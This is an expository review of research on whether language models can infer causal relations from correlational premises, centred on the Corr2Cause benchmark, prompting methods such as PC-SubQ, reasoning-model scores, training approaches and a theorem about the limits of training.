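Corr2Cause appeared during a dispute about whether language models reason about causes or only repeat what people have written about them. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that the models repeat what people have written. As Roy and Parbhoo (2026) summarise the argument in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, training text contains many statements of causal fact, and a model that has learned to recite them can appear to make inferences. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues were more optimistic in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), having found strong performance on causal arguments that can draw on knowledge. Kıcıman and his co-author Amit Sharma discussed the paper on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* and described a future in which language models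 make causal methods easier to adopt.

The low Corr2Cause scores of 2023 don't contradict Kıcıman's findings, because Corr2Cause removes the help a model can get from knowing about the events in question. Sgouritsa and colleagues give the example of a test that asks which of two events caused the other, "The driver turned the wipers on" or "It started raining". A model that knows what wipers are for will answer correctly, and such knowledge is useful in a causal analysis even if the model only absorbed it from text. In Corr2Cause the variables are just called A and B, so there is nothing to know about them. The low scores fit the parrot thesis, but they are weak evidence for it, since the models also had to answer in one word and may not have known the conventions of causal discovery. If the thesis is right, later models should also fail on causal questions whose answers they cannot have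 read.

Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *Brain in a Vat*, made a broader sceptical case, comparing a language model to a brain that a computer feeds with illusions, so that its words never connect with real things. They note that GPT-4 did better in school subjects that reward cramming, such as history, than in mathematics or physics, and they cite a study in which models' deductions relied more on the meanings of words than on logical form. Low scores on Corr2Cause's questions about A and B are consistent with that part of the argument. But Corr2Cause can't show that a model needs contact with the world, because its rules concern only the relations listed in the premise, and a model without such contact could answer every question correctly.

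Jin discussed the study with the podcast host Daniel Filan in November 2024, in *Zhijing Jin on LLMs, Causality, and Multi-Agent Systems*. Jin said that existing models, including some recent GPT models, were "maybe only marginally above random", and contrasted the task with asking whether smoking causes cancer, which a model can answer by remembering the literature. The idea for the task came from how people have to work out what causes what from news articles and anecdotes. When Filan asked what else the models' weakness might predict, Jin complained that chatbots tend to answer an important question with a list of five factors instead of identifying the problem. That is an impression from using chatbots, and the experiments on abstract graphs did not test it.

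### Eight prompts for one question

A month later, Sgouritsa and colleagues at Google DeepMind published PC-SubQ, a method that takes a model through the PC algorithm one step at a time by replacing each Corr2Cause question with eight smaller ones. In the first two, the model sets up the starting graph and removes links. In the next four it deals with colliders, the hardest part, and in the seventh it adds any other arrows that follow. In the eighth it judges whether the hypothesis is true of the resulting graph.

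One to four worked examples precede the question in most steps, and eleven precede it in the last. Each prompt includes the answers needed from earlier steps but leaves out the reasoning behind them to keep the prompt short. Each step takes two calls to the model, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, so each Corr2Cause question takes sixteen calls.

PC-SubQ had a higher F1 than five other prompting methods on all five models in the study. The largest reported gain was for Google's PaLM 2, whose F1 rose from 30 with ordinary worked examples to 64 with PC-SubQ. But according to Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, most of the models stayed below 50, and nearly all gained less than ten points over the best alternative.

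PaLM 2 was almost always right on questions with two, three or four variables, and did worse with five or six. The drop is more informative than the high accuracy on the smaller graphs, where so few hypotheses are valid that always answering "no" would also score almost perfectly.

Sgouritsa and colleagues describe their results as robust to renaming and rewording, but their check differed from the one Jin and colleagues ran on fine-tuned models. Sgouritsa's team changed the letters and phrases in their prompts and worked examples, and left the test questions as they were. PaLM 2's score did not fall after renaming and fell only slightly after rewording. This is good evidence that the model was not just matching the test questions to similar-looking examples, but it does not show how the model would do on test questions that use Z, Y and X. PaLM 2 also correctly answered two questions written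 as everyday stories, though two are too few to establish much.

Splitting the task up can also show where an answer went wrong. In one published case, the model built the correct graph but failed at the last step because it treated an undirected link as an arrow.

### Reasoning models

In July 2025 Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar reported much higher scores from reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before answering. They tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller 70-billion-parameter version of R1 built on Meta's Llama 3.3. They gave each model the whole task in a single prompt, and also tried splitting it into four prompts, one each for the links, the colliders, the remaining directions and the verdict on the hypothesis. A short program passed each result to the next prompt.

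| Model | F1, one prompt | F1, four stages | Tokens per question, one prompt | Tokens per question, four stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 66.28 | 83.83 | about 4,000 | about 11,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.57 | 79.83 | about 8,000 | over 25,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 48.56 | 65.33 | not given | not given |

All these scores are well above what guessing can achieve. The test contains 180 valid hypotheses. With one prompt, o3-mini answered "yes" 161 times and was correct 113 times. With four stages, it answered "yes" 154 times and was correct 140 times. DeepSeek-R1's recall figures don't correspond to whole numbers out of 180, so its scores probably leave out some questions. o3-mini used almost three times as many tokens with four stages as with one prompt. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the extra stages raised the computing time for the whole test from about 47 to 220 GPU-hours.

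Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar report a "nearly threefold" improvement, which matches the ratio of their score of 83.83 to GPT-4's 29.08 in 2023, but the prompt changed as well as the model. GPT-4 had to answer a plain question in one word, whereas the 2025 prompt describes the model as an expert in the PC algorithm, names the algorithm's steps and asks for step-by-step reasoning. So the comparison can't show how much better the newer models are at finding a method for themselves.

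The prompt is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because naming the algorithm helps most if the model can carry it out. Sgouritsa and colleagues had also tried suggesting the PC algorithm to their five older models, but this worked less well than their eight steps, which still left most of the models below 50.

Scores for the separate stages show how well each model did so.

| Model | Links | Colliders | Remaining directions | Final answer |
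|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100 | 99 | 95 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 99 | 90 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83 | 76 | 70 | 58 |

The two larger models found the links and colliders almost perfectly and lost most of their points in later stages. (The smaller model's final score of 58 conflicts with the 65.33 that the paper gives elsewhere.) The stages measure different things, so o3-mini's drop from 95 to 84 doesn't show that its reasoning got worse. One wrong arrow can make several answers wrong, and the last stage also depends on definitions that the questions leave out, such as what counts as a collider.

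The researchers also compared the 70-billion-parameter reasoning model with the ordinary Llama 3.3, using about 100 premises for which Llama had got some links wrong and the reasoning model had got them all right. A single stated independence between two variables is enough to remove the link between them, but the pairs that Llama got wrong had an average of 2.86 such statements, compared with 4.13 for the pairs it got right. Llama often seemed to remove a link only after several such statements, as if it were weighing evidence rather than applying a rule. The reasoning model took an average of 66 small steps and often rechecked links. Because the researchers chose premises on which the reasoning model was perfect, the comparison illustrates how the two models differ but not how often.

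These results count against the strongest form of the parrot thesis. o3-mini recovered nearly all the links and colliders for hundreds of abstract premises. A model may have read descriptions of the PC algorithm, but it is very unlikely to have memorised the answers for so many premises. However, public test questions can end up in training data, and Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar used only the original questions. Their results don't show how much these models would be affected by the renaming and rewording that lowered the fine-tuned models' scores, but they give no reason to think the models would fail.

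### Stronger models on a different causal test

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on realistic causal data analysis. Each task gives the model a story that describes what causes what, and most also require it to analyse data with code. Every model recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, but the models differed much more in judging whether the graph and the data could answer the question.

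GPT-6 Astra did best on tasks graded as right or wrong, passing 96.1% of them on the realistic exam and 90.4% on a harder one. The models' most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect could be worked out when the graph did not allow it. Even models that correctly answered nearly every answerable question declined to answer only about half of the unanswerable ones.

Accepting an invalid hypothesis in Corr2Cause is a similar mistake, because it also claims more than the evidence supports. But reading a graph from a story, as in CausalDS, is much easier than working one out from a list of independences. CausalDS scores therefore can't substitute for Corr2Cause scores, and recovering a graph from a story doesn't show that a model can discover one from independences.

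### Training on other causal tasks

The fine-tuned models of 2023 had learned from six sentence templates and six letters used as variable names. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried much more varied training in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*. Their system, UniCo, generated 66,603 examples of eighteen kinds of causal question, written as symbols, code or everyday stories. Some were about the effect of an intervention, and others were about what would have happened if something had been different. UniCo also shuffled the variable names so that a model couldn't learn to treat the earlier name as the cause.

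None of the eighteen kinds of question is the Corr2Cause task. The closest supplies a graph and asks whether two variables are independent, which is the reverse of inferring causal relations from correlations. Dai and colleagues then measured F1 on the 1,162 Corr2Cause test questions, comparing UniCo with two earlier collections of causal training data, CauGym and CDCR.

| Model | Before training | CDCR | CauGym | UniCo |
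|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.3 | 31.8 | 39.4 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.0 | 40.1 | 38.1 | 42.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 22.4 | 24.2 | 30.2 | 35.4 |

Qwen3-4B gained the most and overtook the untrained Qwen3-32B, which is eight times its size and scored 34.5. Olmo's score of 35.4 is harder to interpret because it is barely above the 33.8 that a model would get by accepting only collider hypotheses. Both trained Qwen models finished clearly above that level, so they had probably learned something that helps with unfamiliar causal questions.

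The improvement may not have come from causal knowledge alone. The training answers came from larger models, and the researchers had switched off the Qwen models' thinking mode, so the small models may also have learned to write out longer and more careful working. The comparison with CauGym and CDCR suggests that the content of the training mattered too. The score of 47.7 is still about half that of the best models fine-tuned on Corr2Cause itself. Varied training improved scores less than that fine-tuning did, but its improvement can't have come from learning Corr2Cause's templates.

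### A theorem about the limits of training

Roy and Parbhoo argue that the failure is built into the usual ways of teaching a model, including fine-tuning, giving it worked examples, and preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Their proof treats all three as *kernel predictors*, which judge a new case by its similarity to earlier ones under a fixed measure.

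Suppose such a predictor has to score a right answer y⁺ above a wrong answer y⁻ to the same question x. The theorem limits the difference between the two scores:

s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) ≤ Bκ√(2δ).

Here B is the maximum size of the predictor's weights, κ is the maximum size of its internal representation of any input, and δ measures how different the two representations are, with 0 meaning identical. The scores can't differ by more than the size of the weights multiplied by the distance between the representations, and that distance is at most κ√(2δ). If κ is 1, the scores can differ by at most 0.2B when δ is 0.02, and by at most 0.02B when δ is 0.0002. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks as graphs grow, because the right and wrong answers then share almost all their text, so the weights would have to grow without limit to keep the scores apart.

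The inequality is correct, but whether it explains the behaviour of language models depends on its assumptions.

- *Fixed similarity.* A network behaves like a kernel predictor only in the "lazy" regime, in which training hardly changes its internal features. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that networks can leave this regime and learn new features. The theorem also doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.
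- *Shared text.* The argument that δ shrinks relies on the two sequences having most of their words in common. That is true of "yes" and "no" after any long document, so the same argument would make it hard to judge whether a long review is favourable, which small models do well.
- *Growing graphs.* The limit tightens as variables are added, but it doesn't rule out success at any particular size. RoBERTa-Large MNLI scored 94.74 on graphs of up to six variables after ordinary fine-tuning.

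The paper's main illustration also misdescribes the task by presenting a chain and a fork with identical premises but opposite labels. The two graphs are in the same equivalence class, so Corr2Cause gives them the same labels.

As a remedy, Roy and Parbhoo propose A-CBO. A language model suggests several candidate graphs, and a separate program picks questions such as "Does D change if we set A?" The model answers them, and the program uses the answers to update the probability of each graph. GLM-5.1, a 2026 reasoning model, had an F1 of 34.2 when asked directly and 93.2 with A-CBO. These scores are averages over the six types of hypothesis on a set of 7,524 questions, so they are not comparable with the o3-mini scores.

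This procedure involves no actual interventions. The model answers from the same premise, which often doesn't determine the direction of an arrow, yet the published algorithm ends by choosing a single graph. This fits poorly with a task in which a hypothesis must hold in every compatible graph.

Roy and Parbhoo's larger test, with 7 to 24 variables, can't settle the question either, because all 18,000 of its hypotheses are invalid. A program that always answered "no" would score 100%. In their main comparison, A-CBO with GLM-5.1 averaged 86.0% and a fine-tuned RoBERTa averaged 52.2%. RoBERTa therefore accepted far too many invalid hypotheses, but the test can't show whether either method would recognise a valid one.

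### Supplied algorithms and outside programs

The best results without training on Corr2Cause came when models were given a method to follow. One can argue that following a given method still counts as causal reasoning, because formal causal reasoning only requires applying the rules correctly, not inventing them. A statistics student who learns the PC algorithm from a textbook and applies it correctly to a new problem has reasoned about causes.

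A sceptic can reply that the causal insight came from the people who designed the algorithm. Someone could delete links and add arrows correctly without knowing that the arrows can be used to predict the results of experiments. On this view, o3-mini's success shows only that it can follow instructions about diagrams.

The objection is stronger against some methods than others. PC-SubQ specifies every step and demonstrates it with examples, so the model mainly has to imitate the examples. The single prompt for o3-mini only names the steps. For example, it instructs the model to apply "Meek rules" to the remaining links without defining them. The model has to recall the rules, apply them in the right order and relate the result to the hypothesis, which is close to what a student would have to do in an exam.

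A model that can call a program to run the PC algorithm has much less to do itself. Sgouritsa and colleagues point out that the model would still have to recognise the problem, put the premise into the right form and decide when to call the program. They regard tools and unaided skill as complementary, as with multiplication, since a tool may not always be available. In Corr2Cause, translating the premise is easy because every premise follows the same format. A model that scored highly with such a program would therefore be useful to someone who needed the answer, but its score would be little evidence of its own reasoning ability.

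The work around the program is much harder with real research data. Jin's later lecture slides, *Multi-Agent LLMs to Assist Causal Reasoning in Science*, separate questions that common sense can answer, such as why the ground is wet, from questions that need data, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Jin's group has built a system for the second kind. It takes a language model through eleven decisions, such as whether the data come from a randomised trial, to choose among seven statistical methods, and then has the model write and run the code.

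The slides also report results for 28 combinations of models and prompting methods on such problems. The best chose the right statistical method for 93% of artificial datasets and 77% of real ones. The lowest average error in the estimated effect was 8% on artificial data but 49% on real data. Even with the formulas available in code, deciding which one to use and whether its assumptions held still required judgement.

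A more direct test of models' own reasoning on Corr2Cause would give a reasoning model only the premise, the hypothesis and the necessary definitions, with room to think but no mention of the PC algorithm. The closest result is Roy and Parbhoo's score of 34.2 for GLM-5.1 when asked the question directly. It suggests that mentioning the algorithm may matter a great deal, but the evidence is weak because the test set was different and there are doubts about the paper. Repeating such a test with renamed variables and carefully reworded hypotheses would show whether the model's method was general or worked only on the familiar form of the questions.
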